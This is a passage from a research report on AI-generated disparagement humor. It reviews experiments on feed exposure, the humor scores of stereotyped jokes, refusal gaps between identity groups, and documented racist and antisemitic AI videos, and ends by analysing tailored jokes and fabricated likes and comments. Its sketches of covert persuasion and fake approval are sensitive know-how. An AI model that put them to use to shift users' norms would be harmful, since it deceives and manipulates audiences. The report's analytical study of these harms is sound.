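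In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied content closer to this report's subject. An Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced the personalized feeds of about two million users with randomly chosen posts. Kalra analyzed how active users of the Hindi version responded to "toxic" posts, many of which attacked Muslims. In the first month, users with random feeds saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts and shared 20 percent fewer. Sharing fell less than exposure because these users became 18 percent more likely to share the toxic posts they did see.

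The response also depended on what users had seen before. Random feeds showed more toxic posts to people who had previously seen very few, about 13 in a month instead of 10, but these users did not share more of them. Users who had previously seen the largest number of toxic posts saw 49 percent fewer and shared 34 percent fewer. This fits the view that hostile material has little effect on people with no taste for it, though three extra posts a month is a small increase.

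Kalra also built a model in which users treat their feed as evidence of what their own social group finds acceptable:

s = q^θ × p^(1 − θ)

Here s is the toxic share of the posts a user passes on, q is the toxic share of his feed, p is the share he would choose by his own taste, and θ is the influence of the feed. Kalra estimated θ at 0.16. Doubling the toxic share of a feed would therefore raise the toxic share of what a user passes on by about 12 percent, because 2 to the power 0.16 is about 1.12. A tenfold increase would raise it by only about 45 percent. These figures imply that each additional toxic post matters less than the one before, which matches the ceiling prediction. But they depend on the model's assumptions, and the experiment mostly reduced exposure for the heaviest viewers, so it did not test large increases.

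A survey of about 8,400 users found no difference in political attitudes after the experiment and could rule out changes as small as five percentage points. However, the reported questions covered a wealth tax and affirmative action, not prejudice against Muslims or tolerance of discrimination. Users who had seen the most toxic content also reported spending more time on other platforms, where they may have found more of it.

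The largest reduction in exposure had no measurable effect on behavior. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on the neighborhood platform Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. A filter reduced views of offensive comments by 12 percent in the first trial and views of offensive posts by 95 percent in the second. Neither reduction significantly changed how often people visited, what else they read or how much they posted, including how much offensive material. The trials could reliably detect differences as small as 0.02 standard deviations.

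The researchers didn't measure attitudes, so users may have changed their opinions without changing how they used the site. Unfiltered users in the first trial also saw few offensive comments, an average of about two in a month. Nextdoor users post under their real names among neighbors, who give them other evidence of what is acceptable.

Grüning and Katsaros compare their result with an earlier study of Facebook by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. In that study, hiding comments had no significant effect on the people who posted them, but people whose comments Facebook removed with a notice became less likely to post similar ones. A norm-based account would predict this difference, because only people who receive a notice learn that the platform disapproves. But they may simply have feared losing their accounts.

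## What AI systems produce and what reaches people's feeds

The experiments on social media feeds changed how much hostile material people saw, regardless of who made it. AI systems can add to the disparagement humor people see only if they write jokes people find funny, some of those jokes belittle social groups, and platforms show them to users. All three already happen, but nobody seems to have measured how often an ordinary user sees such jokes.

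### How funny machine-made jokes are

In a 2024 study, people rated jokes without knowing who had written them. Nearly 70 percent rated ChatGPT's jokes funnier than those of ordinary people, and about 25 percent preferred the human jokes, USC Today reported. Toplyn and Amir (2025), in *Can AI Make Us Laugh?*, set a harder test by comparing jokes from Witscript, an AI joke generator, with those of a professional joke writer. The audience laughed as much at Witscript's jokes as at the writer's.

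In *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor* (Joshi, 2025), 174 participants rated AI jokes about as highly as human ones and had trouble telling them apart. They liked the AI jokes better when they didn't know the source, so labeling AI jokes might make them somewhat less appealing.

Results for images are mixed. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025) compared memes made by people, by people with AI help, and by AI alone. On average, raters found the AI-only memes the funniest and most creative. Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* reports that the AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o and that people still made the top-rated memes. The latter matters because feeds tend to show the most successful posts rather than average ones. In another study, mentioned in Axios' *AI asks* (2025), GPT-4o outperformed people in text humor but not in image-based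 humor.

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is now several generations old, so these comparisons probably understate what current systems can do. *HumorRank* (2026) is newer, but it compares nine models with each other, not with people. Two language models judged the jokes by repeatedly choosing the funnier of two. Their rankings correlated at 0.889, which means the rankings differed on the order of only two of the 36 possible pairs of models. Small models trained for humor did as well as far larger ones, so good jokes don't require the most expensive systems.

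### Stereotypes and humor scores

Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, tested whether AI-written jokes get higher humor scores when they contain stereotypes or toxic language. From about 540,000 Reddit jokes, they selected those that a classifier labeled as stereotyped and removed the punchlines. They discarded the openings that still contained a stereotype and sampled 10,000 of the rest. Six openly available models (three sizes of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B) each wrote five new punchlines per opening. The models also wrote punchlines in the style of 50 famous comedians, which brought the total to about 15 million jokes. The researchers couldn't afford to test the leading commercial models.

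The researchers measured each joke's humor with a program trained on Reddit users' votes on jokes and with a large language model that rated the joke as not funny, amusing or hilarious. They measured stereotypes and toxicity with specialized classifiers and a language model's ratings.

When the models weren't imitating comedians, about 55 percent of their jokes contained stereotypes according to the classifier and 58 percent according to the language model. Every opening came from a stereotyped joke, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The two measures of toxicity disagreed, at 71 and 35 percent. Imitating comedians raised all four averages by about one to five percentage points. When the researchers told two of the models not to be offensive, the stereotyped share fell from about 61 percent to 52 percent for one and 44 percent for the other, but the toxic share hardly changed.

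For the main comparison, Dogra and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of the five punchlines for each opening. Across the six models, average humor scores were up to 7 percent higher for stereotyped jokes and about 6 percent higher for toxic ones. The paper's summary reports gains of 10 to 21 percent, which seem to be the largest results for individual models. The language model rated 81 percent of strongly stereotyped jokes hilarious, compared with 69 percent of jokes without stereotypes. Its humor ratings correlated weakly with stereotypes (0.10) and toxicity (0.21).

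Neither scorer is a person. One reproduces the taste of Reddit users, and the other calls most jokes hilarious. The researchers therefore added a check with human ratings of AI-written satirical headlines from an earlier study. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Model that wrote the headlines | Stereotyped, among headlines people found funny | Stereotyped, among headlines people did not find funny |
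|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 of 44 | 6 of 38 |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 39 | 5 of 55 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 8 of 34 | 10 of 65 |

For all three models, stereotypes were more common in the funny headlines, with an overall rate of 21 percent, compared with 13 percent in the others. If the headlines were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 13, so the human evidence is suggestive at best. The toxicity figures don't strengthen it, because the language model that rated the headlines also labeled more than 80 percent of the original, serious versions toxic.

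### How selecting for engagement could favor disparagement

Even a weak link between disparagement and humor scores can noticeably raise the share of disparaging jokes that get published when someone publishes only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 10 percent of a large batch of jokes are disparaging, that these score half a standard deviation higher on average, and that scores follow a bell curve. The correlation is then about 0.15, which is between the two correlations that Dogra and colleagues found. If a creator posts the top tenth of the batch, about 20 percent of the posts will be disparaging. The share rises to 28 percent for the top hundredth and 36 percent for the top thousandth.

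This outcome can arise without anyone intending it. A creator may make more of whatever got views, a platform may promote posts that people watch to the end, and a company may train a model on what users liked. Dogra and colleagues use the term "bias amplification loop" for the combination of models that write harmful jokes and scorers that reward them. They didn't run such a loop, however, because no model in their study learned from the scores.

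The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who used AI tools to make anti-Muslim "slop", or cheap, mass-produced content, for British audiences. He told reporters his English was too poor to understand the posts and he knew only that they were getting views. The reporters doubted that he could have missed the visual clues, but his other accounts shared Quran verses, so hostility to Muslims is an unlikely motive. Much of what he posted was open hate or deception rather than humor, but the incentive to post whatever gets views would also apply to jokes.

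Ranking systems can also reduce the amount of disparagement humor in people's feeds. If many viewers hide offensive jokes or leave the platform, a system that counts those reactions will promote fewer such jokes. Whether ranking increases or reduces disparagement humor depends on who is watching and which reactions the system counts.

### Which groups the models will joke about

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and this affects which groups the models' jokes target. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, tested this by swapping only the identities of the people involved. They used five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.

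In the first task, the researchers asked the models for a joke by a member of one group about another group, then swapped the groups. They used 80 request templates, some benign and some malicious, and 33 identities. The models refused more often when a member of a privileged group was joking about a marginalized one. On average, the four models other than Grok 4 refused 71 percent of requests for an American's joke about Chinese people, but 41 percent of requests for a Chinese person's joke about Americans. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest gap, refusing jokes by wealthy people about poor people 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. Grok 4 had much smaller gaps for nearly every pair.

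These refusals reduce the supply of jokes about groups such as Muslims and gay people, the kind that Ford's group found to affect tolerance. But 29 percent of the requests for an American's joke about Chinese people succeeded. Some of those jokes may not have been disparaging, since some of the templates were benign.

The other two tasks used existing jokes. Kim and colleagues started with 10,000 jokes, of which GPT-4.1 labeled 4,143 as disparagement humor. They narrowed these to 1,224 candidates and kept the 737 on which all three human reviewers of each joke agreed. They also used 400 jokes that mention no social identity.

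In the second task, a version of Grok 4 and the other four models judged why a speaker had told a joke. For the 400 jokes that mention no identity, they judged the speaker malicious 46 percent of the time when an able-bodied person was joking to a physically disabled listener, and 21 percent when the roles were reversed. Such gaps were usually larger when the joke disparaged a third group. When a White speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, the models judged the speaker malicious 73 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when a Black speaker told the joke to a White listener.

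In the third task, the models replied in character as the listener, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well the listener took the joke. When the characters had detailed identities but no stated relationship, marginalized listeners played by GPT-4o averaged 2.5 for a privileged speaker's jokes, while privileged listeners averaged 4.1 when the roles were reversed. These ratings measure simulated reactions, not those of real people.

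Kim and colleagues object that the models rely on identity labels instead of the content and the situation. They don't want models to treat every speaker alike, though, because the same joke can mean different things from different people. Betz and DiDonato found that human audiences make similar distinctions with jokes that punch down. Taking the speaker into account is difficult on social media because viewers and moderation systems often can't tell who the speaker is, as with the man in Pakistan who ran a page called Britain Today.

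### Documented cases

Journalists and advocacy groups have documented many AI-made posts, mostly videos, that belittle social groups. They often count disparagement humor together with open hate and with deceptive posts, which work only if viewers think a fake event is real.

Google released its video generator Veo 3 in May 2025. Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop* describes short TikTok videos apparently made with it. Many took the form of jokes, such as scenes showing Black people as monkeys or South Asian men fleeing from soap. Others showed drivers running over protesters. One comment endorsing the racism got more than 2,000 likes, so some viewers saw approval of the racism along with the joke.

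The most viewed video in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) is a joke in which a White man tells South Asian people arriving in a small boat that they can enter only if they use deodorant. Other videos in the investigation show soldiers shooting at migrants.

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Used To Spread Holocaust Denial and Glorify Hitler* describes an Instagram clip in which a celebrity uses money to "fish" for Jews, and others in which women at sporting events clean or wash dishes. Futurism's *Funny Farm* describes Sora clips mocking fat people, including one with 56,000 likes. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* covers fake footage of immigration arrests, which is deception rather than humor.

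Safeguards blocked only some hateful requests to AI video generators. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports that four generators complied with such requests at least 40 percent of the time, with Sora 2 complying least often.

The most systematic collection is *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, published in 2026 by CyberWell, an organization that monitors antisemitism online. CyberWell confirmed that 307 AI-made posts from January 2025 to February 2026 were antisemitic. A third showed Jews as greedy, and about a fifth contained violent rhetoric linked to current events. CyberWell doesn't say how many of the posts were jokes.

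| Source | Items counted | Audience | Kind of material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Matters | 19 videos with view counts | About 32 million views | Jokes and open hate |
| The Bureau of Investigative Journalism | TikTok videos, total not given | Almost 8.5 million views | Jokes and violent fantasies |
| Global Project Against Hate and Extremism | One "fishing" clip | Over 380,000 likes in six days | Joke |
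| CyberWell | 307 posts | Over 30 million views | Jokes, stereotypes and open hate |
| 404 Media | One video | 4 million views | Deception |

The number of posts can be a poor guide to exposure because a few videos can draw a large share of the views. In the Media Matters collection, one video of a police officer shooting at a Black person accounts for 14.2 million views, or 44 percent of the total, while the median video had about 383,000. View counts also don't measure how many people watched, since one person can watch a clip several times.

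None of these collections shows how common such posts are, because the organizations searched specifically for hateful material. In CyberWell's collection, for example, 98.4 percent of the posts dated from June 2025 or later. CyberWell takes this as evidence of a sharp rise, which is plausible given the new video tools, but older posts may also have disappeared or been harder to find.

CyberWell reported that platforms had removed 63.5 percent of the posts, with rates ranging from 88 percent on TikTok down to 28 percent on YouTube and 20 percent on X. The posts that stayed up typically relied on humor, coded language, stereotypes or disclaimers such as "#satire". If this pattern is general, jokes make up a larger share of the posts left after moderation than of the posts users originally made. That would be a poor outcome if, as Ford's experiments suggest, jokes make prejudiced people more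 tolerant of discrimination in cases where serious insults do not.

By 2026 such material had also appeared in advertising. *AI-generated ads raise fresh concerns over racist online content* (Ramesh, 2026) describes an AI-generated YouTube ad for a self-improvement app that mocked accents and used racist stereotypes. Ramesh also reports a complaint by the game publisher Finji that TikTok had run AI-altered versions of Finji's ads, with racist and sexist imagery, without the publisher's approval. TikTok disputed parts of this account. Ramesh doesn't say how many people saw either campaign.

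The OECD's *AI-Generated TikTok Videos Spread Sexist and Racist Stereotypes* (2026) records a case from March of cartoons about fruit and vegetables that spread sexist and racist stereotypes to millions of viewers and made money for their creators. A later OECD entry, *AI-Generated Videos Sexualizing Slavery in Brazil Spark Outrage and Harm* (2026), covers more than 150 YouTube channels with videos that romanticized slavery. These videos were also racist and made money, but they were not jokes.

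### What platforms pay

The man behind Britain Today said this one Facebook page earned him about $1,500 a month through Meta's program for paying creators. Meta paid nearly $3 billion to 16 million accounts in 2025, according to Landymore's *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (2026), which covers an Australian investigation that found neo-Nazi accounts in the same program. That averages less than $190 per account for the year, so if his claim is true, his page earned nearly 100 times the average. Stuff's *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (2026) notes that Meta doesn't publish what individual pages earn. Meta says it stops paying creators who break its rules.

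ISD's *Hate for profit* (November 2025) described a network run from Sri Lanka that posted anti-migrant material for British audiences, apparently just for money. It had more than 100 Facebook pages and groups with 1.6 million followers in total. The operator claims to have earned $300,000, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. He also runs an academy that teaches others how to earn money on Facebook.

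The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 11 accounts that had posted racist AI videos and also listed products in TikTok's shop, where sellers usually receive up to 20 percent of each sale. TikTok said only three of the accounts it was asked about had made any sales, and it removed 23 videos.

The largest estimate comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Monetising Hate* (2026). The group projects that 100 English-language YouTube channels it classifies as publishing hate speech will bring in $13.3 million from advertising in 2026, about $6 million of it for YouTube. One channel accounts for about a sixth of the total. The estimate isn't limited to AI-made videos or to jokes, and it depends on the group's own definition of hate speech.

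$6 million is about 0.01 percent of the $60 billion YouTube took in during 2025. Woods (2026), in *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money*, therefore doubts that YouTube tolerates hate for the revenue. He thinks the more likely reason is that enforcement takes staff time and loses creators' goodwill, while doing nothing has few drawbacks for the company. Individual creators, however, can make a living from the same sums.

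YouTube has acted against some mass-produced AI video. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, that it had removed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views. YouTube still allows AI-generated videos under certain rules but won't pay every creator who makes them, according to McClure (2026) in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*. The 16 channels had more than 150 times as many views as all the posts CyberWell collected, which had 30 million. The two figures cover different platforms and periods, but they show that 30 million views can be small compared with the total audience for AI video.

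### The share of an ordinary feed

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of an ordinary user's feed is disparagement humor, or how much of that humor AI systems made. GPT-4.1 found 4,143 disparaging jokes among 10,000, but that share can't be used as an estimate because the 10,000 came from a collection of jokes rather than a feed.

To find out, researchers would need to record what a random sample of users sees and have people classify the posts by a fixed definition. If 0.5 percent of posts met that definition, estimating the share to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 independently sampled posts, and more in practice because posts in the same feed resemble each other. Identifying which posts AI had made would be harder still, because creators don't always label AI content and Joshi's participants struggled to recognize it even in 2025.

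Average exposure would also not show who sees the jokes. In Kalra's study of an Indian platform, some users saw far more toxic posts than others. If disparaging jokes are similarly concentrated, most people may rarely see one while a minority sees them every day. Researchers would need to measure users' prejudice as well as their exposure to learn whether the jokes mainly reach the people whose tolerance of prejudice they are most likely to change.

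## What cheap, personalized jokes would change

The fear that AI-made jokes will make people more tolerant of prejudice depends on five premises:

1. Disparaging jokes make prejudiced listeners more tolerant of discrimination.
2. AI increases how many of these jokes such listeners see.
3. Personalization sends the jokes to prejudiced listeners.
4. A joke in a feed still signals what other people accept.
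5. The effects last or add up.

There is moderate evidence that disparaging jokes make prejudiced listeners more tolerant of prejudice, though probably by less than the published experiments suggest. AI has made the jokes cheap to produce, but nobody has measured how many more of them people now see. We don't know whether the effects last or add up, because almost every experiment ended within minutes of the last joke.

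Personalization may weaken the signal. A joke written to suit one man's taste is more likely to amuse him, but it gives him less evidence of what anyone else would accept.

### Sending the jokes to the people they affect most

Personalization can mean choosing who sees a joke or writing the joke to suit someone. The choice of audience matters because the effect depends on the listener's prejudice. As a simple model, suppose a joke changes a listener's tolerance of discrimination by

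effect = b × z

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the listener's prejudice exceeds the average, and b is the interaction effect in standard units. Someone with average prejudice doesn't change, someone more prejudiced becomes more tolerant of discrimination, and someone less prejudiced becomes less tolerant of it. If prejudice follows a bell curve, these changes average to zero over the whole population. Among people more than one standard deviation above the average, about 16 percent of the population, z averages 1.525, so the average effect is about 1.53b.

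A platform usually doesn't know how prejudiced its users are, but it can see which posts they enjoy. In the comedy experiment by Weber and colleagues, benevolent sexism correlated at .20 with how funny people found the sexist clip. If that correlation held in general, the 16 percent of users most amused by such jokes would average only about 0.3 standard deviations (0.2 × 1.525) above the mean in prejudice. The table illustrates, rather than forecasts, the average effect on each audience in standard deviations of tolerance.

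| Value of b | Everyone | The most prejudiced 16 percent | The 16 percent most amused by such jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the 2014 experiment on a Muslim employee, the slopes relating prejudice to tolerance after anti-Muslim and neutral jokes differed by 0.56. Using that value here assumes that the two groups had the same average and spread on both measures. Because 0.56 is probably too high, the table also includes 0.1. The replications by McLatchie and Thomae suggest a value of roughly zero for a much more extreme outcome, willingness to rape.

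A joke affects the most prejudiced listeners just as much when everyone sees it as when only they do. When everyone sees it, the average change for the whole population is zero because other people move the other way, but that doesn't help an employee whose supervisor is among the most prejudiced. Targeting therefore doesn't make any single joke more harmful to that supervisor's staff. It adds to the harm if it shows him more jokes than he would otherwise see, or if it removes from the audience the people who would have objected.

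Targeting by taste would also improve as a platform observed more reactions. If people's reactions to different clips correlated at 0.3, their reactions to ten clips together would correlate with prejudice at about 0.33, up from 0.20 for one clip, and adding more clips could not raise that above about 0.37. These figures may be too low, because hostile sexism probably predicts amusement better than benevolent sexism does. But feeds have ranked posts by predicted engagement for years, so much of this sorting happens whether people or machines write the jokes.

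AI could still make the sorting easier, because it can produce many versions of a joke and let a platform find an audience for each. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with harmless ads on Meta's platforms. They had language models write ads to appeal to women, men, young adults or older adults, then ran them without telling Meta whom to target. The wording alone shifted delivery toward the intended group by up to 8 percent. But when Meta's system did not associate an ad's subject with a group, rewording the ad did not shift delivery toward that group and sometimes reduced its reach among them. Someone who makes disparaging jokes would therefore not need to know who is prejudiced, but would depend on the platform's predictions.

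### How much tailoring adds to a message

Most of the relevant evidence on whether a tailored joke works better on the person who receives it concerns political arguments, and in the largest study tailoring added very little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some were trained on personal details such as age and party. Personalization moved opinions by an additional 0.43 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalizing added more than one point. By comparison, models simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and instructing them to supply plenty of facts and evidence added another 2.29 points.

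Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which reports two preregistered experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. GPT-4's messages about immigration and schools moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and messages written for the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of two points or more, so they would have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and his colleagues found.

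The main contrary evidence comes from debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 in short, timed rounds. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with human opponents who lacked these facts, GPT-4 with them raised the odds that a participant would move toward its side by 81 percent (confidence interval 26 to 161 percent). Without them, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 percent, which was not significant. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts was only just significant (p = .04). Human debaters who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

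This experiment suggests that tailoring can sometimes help a good deal, but an experiment with 85 times as many people gives a more precise estimate of the usual gain. The gain was also not statistically significant on topics where people held strong opinions. The estimated gain on those topics was still 64 percent, so the lack of significance may be due more to the smaller number of debates than to participants' stubbornness.

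Poor tailoring can also make a message less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A joke that appeals to a resentment the reader doesn't have might fail in the same way, since he may wonder why anyone thought he would enjoy it.

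Surveys and lab studies may also exaggerate how well tailoring works when people can ignore it. Besides testing who received their ads, El Fraihi and colleagues measured likes, comments, shares and saves in campaigns aimed at the four groups. Personalized ads did not get significantly more engagement than generic ones, and some versions got less. People's stated preferences predicted these results poorly. When older adults judged which ad their peers would like, they favored the one strategy that significantly reduced engagement in their age group. However, Meta's system chose which users within each group saw an ad, so the comparison was not a true randomized experiment.

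Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared forced and ordinary exposure. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot as their everyday assistant. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some voters' positions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into a conversation. This changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation openly meant to persuade.

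Part of the reason is that 40 percent of the people assigned to covert persuasion never had a conversation in which the subject came up, but that can't explain most of the gap. If the instruction affected only the 60 percent who did have one, the average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect. Jokes in a feed could reach people more easily than these arguments did, because they don't depend on the subject coming up in conversation. But users can scroll past a joke, while participants in the experiments on disparagement humor had to read the jokes they were given.

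### Jokes written for one reader

An argument has to change what a person thinks, but according to prejudiced norm theory, a disparaging joke only has to get him to go along with it. So the small gains from tailoring political messages don't rule out larger gains from tailoring jokes. If tailoring makes a joke more amusing to a prejudiced listener, he should be more likely to take it lightly.

There appears to be no experiment on disparaging jokes written for individual users. *AI Humor Generation* (Kim and Chilton, 2025) came closest to testing tailored humor, but its meme captions were written for fans of Gen Z humor, a far broader target than one person. Kim and Chilton gave language models several additional skills at once, including an understanding of that audience, and compared their captions with those of basic models and with popular captions written by people. Raters liked the skilled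 models' captions better than the basic models' and almost as much as the best human ones. Because the skills were added together, the result doesn't show how much knowledge of the audience contributed.

*One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* suggests that AI memes did well on average because a model learns the most common kinds of humor in its training data, which appeal to broad tastes. The raters came from a general crowdsourcing site, so the study couldn't show whether a narrower audience would have preferred more specific humor. If broad appeal is the main strength of these systems, personalization may improve their jokes less than people expect.

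*Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), an overview of computational humor, recommends tailoring jokes to the user's background, partly because tailored jokes are less likely to offend that user. This protects a Muslim user from jokes about Muslims. But a system that withholds only the jokes likely to offend its user would not withhold these from someone who dislikes Muslims, and such users are the ones the jokes are most likely to make more tolerant of prejudice.

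Tailoring could also help where Ford's work suggests jokes may fail, such as when they are very harsh or when men tell them about women. A system that learned from a user's reactions could find how harsh a joke he would accept, and the maker of an AI video can choose any face and voice for the teller. Both possibilities follow from the theory, but nobody has tested them with AI-made jokes.

How funny people find a joke may also depend on its style, while how acceptable they find it may depend on its topic. Velentza and Bosser (2026) reached this conclusion in *Humor Style Drives Laughter, Topic Shapes Acceptability*, a study of AI-written jokes delivered by a robot. A developer could therefore make a disparaging joke funnier by changing its style without making its topic more acceptable to the listener.

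### Three feeds

Suppose a man who dislikes Muslims sees a joke about them in one of three feeds. In the first, millions have seen the joke and many have applauded it. In the second, an AI system has written the joke for him, and nobody else will see it. In the third, the joke is just as private, but the system has added fake likes and approving comments. The entries in the table are inferences from prejudiced norm theory, not results.

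| Feed | How well the joke suits him | What it tells him about other people | Chance that he sees an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joke that millions see and applaud | Moderately | A good deal, if he takes the applause as typical | High |
| A private joke written for him | Potentially very well | Almost nothing, if he knows it is private | None |
| A private joke with fabricated approval | Potentially very well | Nothing true, but a good deal if he believes it | None, unless the system adds one |

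Public applause is informative partly because other people can see it too. The man learns that many people enjoyed the joke, and he can expect a colleague who saw it to have noticed its popularity. He then has some reason to think the colleague would regard a similar remark at work as normal.

Even real likes can mislead a viewer, because he usually sees how many people liked a joke but not how many disliked it and moved on. If 50,000 of 10 million viewers like a joke, that is one viewer in 200. A prejudiced minority can therefore look like a majority.

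The private joke gives him no such evidence, because his own laughter doesn't show him that anyone else would laugh. At most he learns that the company behind the system allows such jokes, which might suggest that respectable institutions don't object to them. Better tailoring makes this problem worse, because the more precisely a joke fits his opinions and habits, the clearer it is that the joke was chosen for him and that other people may be seeing something else.

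This weakness depends on whether the reader notices that a joke is private. A private joke can look exactly like a public post, and most people don't ask who else received what they are reading. Someone who assumes that everybody's feed resembles his own may take a run of private jokes as a sign of what the public finds funny. Researchers could measure how common this mistake is by asking users how many other people they think saw a post.

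Fabricated approval would restore the missing signal for anyone who believed it. Suppose the man starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that people around him tolerate such jokes. Suppose also that 60 percent of these jokes get strong applause if people tolerate them, and 20 percent do if people don't. When he sees strong applause he believes is real, he should raise his estimate of the chance that people tolerate the jokes to 75 percent, because 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) is 0.75.

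Now suppose he suspects that half of these jokes carry fabricated applause, whatever people think of them. He would expect to see applause on 80 percent of the jokes if people tolerate them and 60 percent if they don't, so seeing it should raise his estimate that people tolerate them only from 50 to 57 percent. If he thinks all the applause is fake, his estimate should stay at 50 percent.

A little fabrication that nobody suspects could therefore be very effective, but widespread fabrication could ruin the method. It would also weaken the first feed, since users who distrust approval can't tell when it is real. This assumes that people discount what they distrust, but they may not discount it fully. Someone who sees a hundred approving comments may still think many people approve, even if he suspects some are fake.

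### When people think a machine made the joke

Labeling a joke as AI-written doesn't seem to make people find it much less funny. Bower and Steyvers (2021), in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, gave 83 people the same human-written jokes, labeled as the work of either a person or an AI system. On a scale from 0 to 5, the jokes averaged 2.83 with the human label and 2.77 with the AI label. The Bayes factor was 0.14, which is moderate evidence that the label makes no difference. In a separate experiment without labels, 43 participants tended to credit people with the good jokes and AI with the bad ones. They attributed nearly half of the weaker human jokes to AI.

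Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) also found, in *A funny companion*, that people rated Chinese puns about equally funny whether they believed a chatbot or a person was telling them. The 57 participants' brain responses differed, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people made sense of the chatbot's jokes with less effort and then reacted more emotionally, perhaps because the chatbot exceeded low expectations. Rao and her colleagues left out aggressive humor, and Bower and Steyvers left out jokes that seemed sexist or racist, so neither study shows how people react to jokes that belittle a group.

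*Types of humor that robots can play* (Tay, Low and colleagues, 2016) compared jokes told by a humanoid robot with jokes told by a human actor. According to Scientific American, the robot's taped performance scored about half a point below the actor's on a seven-point scale. By Bower and Steyvers' account, people found the human funnier only when the jokes were not disparaging, and disparaging jokes disgusted them less when the robot told them.

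This could affect disparagement humor in two opposite ways. Ford and Ferguson argue that listeners reject a joke when they suspect the teller of malice, and people generally attribute less intention to machines than to other people. A listener who would object to a man's joke about women might therefore let a machine's joke pass and stay in the humor mindset. But a machine without malice also lacks opinions, and if nobody meant the joke, the listener can't learn from it what a person in his situation would approve of. Tay and colleagues' study can't show which effect is larger, because it measured reactions to the jokes, not later tolerance of discrimination. Its robot on a stage was also more obviously a machine than the source of a post in a feed would be.

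People may draw conclusions about machines instead. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), 720 participants learned about the behavior of a chatbot or a human assistant. Immoral behavior by a chatbot made them think worse of chatbots in general, and the same was true for human assistants. In a second study, with 684 people, the researchers named the individual and described it simply as an AI or a human. Bad behavior then lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general but not of humans in general. A user who sees an AI system make a racist joke might therefore conclude that AI systems are racist, without changing his view of what his neighbors would accept.

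*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people talk about "AI slop", found that posters rejected some AI-made content, whatever its quality, simply because no person had created it with care or intention. But people who complain in public may not be typical. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a very short story that was labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written, or left unlabeled. The label had no reliable effect on how much they enjoyed the story or whether they would recommend it, although they thought the version labeled as human-written had taken far longer to write.

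Labeling a joke as machine-made might still affect what audiences see as acceptable, even if it doesn't affect how much they enjoy the joke. If a viewer knows that someone spent an evening drawing a cartoon about Muslims, he has evidence that at least one person cared enough to make it. A cartoon that a machine made in two seconds is weaker evidence of that. This is another reason automated production could make each joke weaker evidence of what people think while increasing the number of jokes.

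### Fabricated approval

The experiments on comments offer some evidence about fabricated approval. Thomas and colleagues staged the audience on their mock websites, and participants became more approving when it seemed amused. Fabricating such an audience now costs almost nothing. Someone could also tailor the audience instead of the joke, by giving the approving accounts the same home town, age and football club as the user. Since people seem to follow their own group more readily than outsiders, this might influence them more than a better punchline would.

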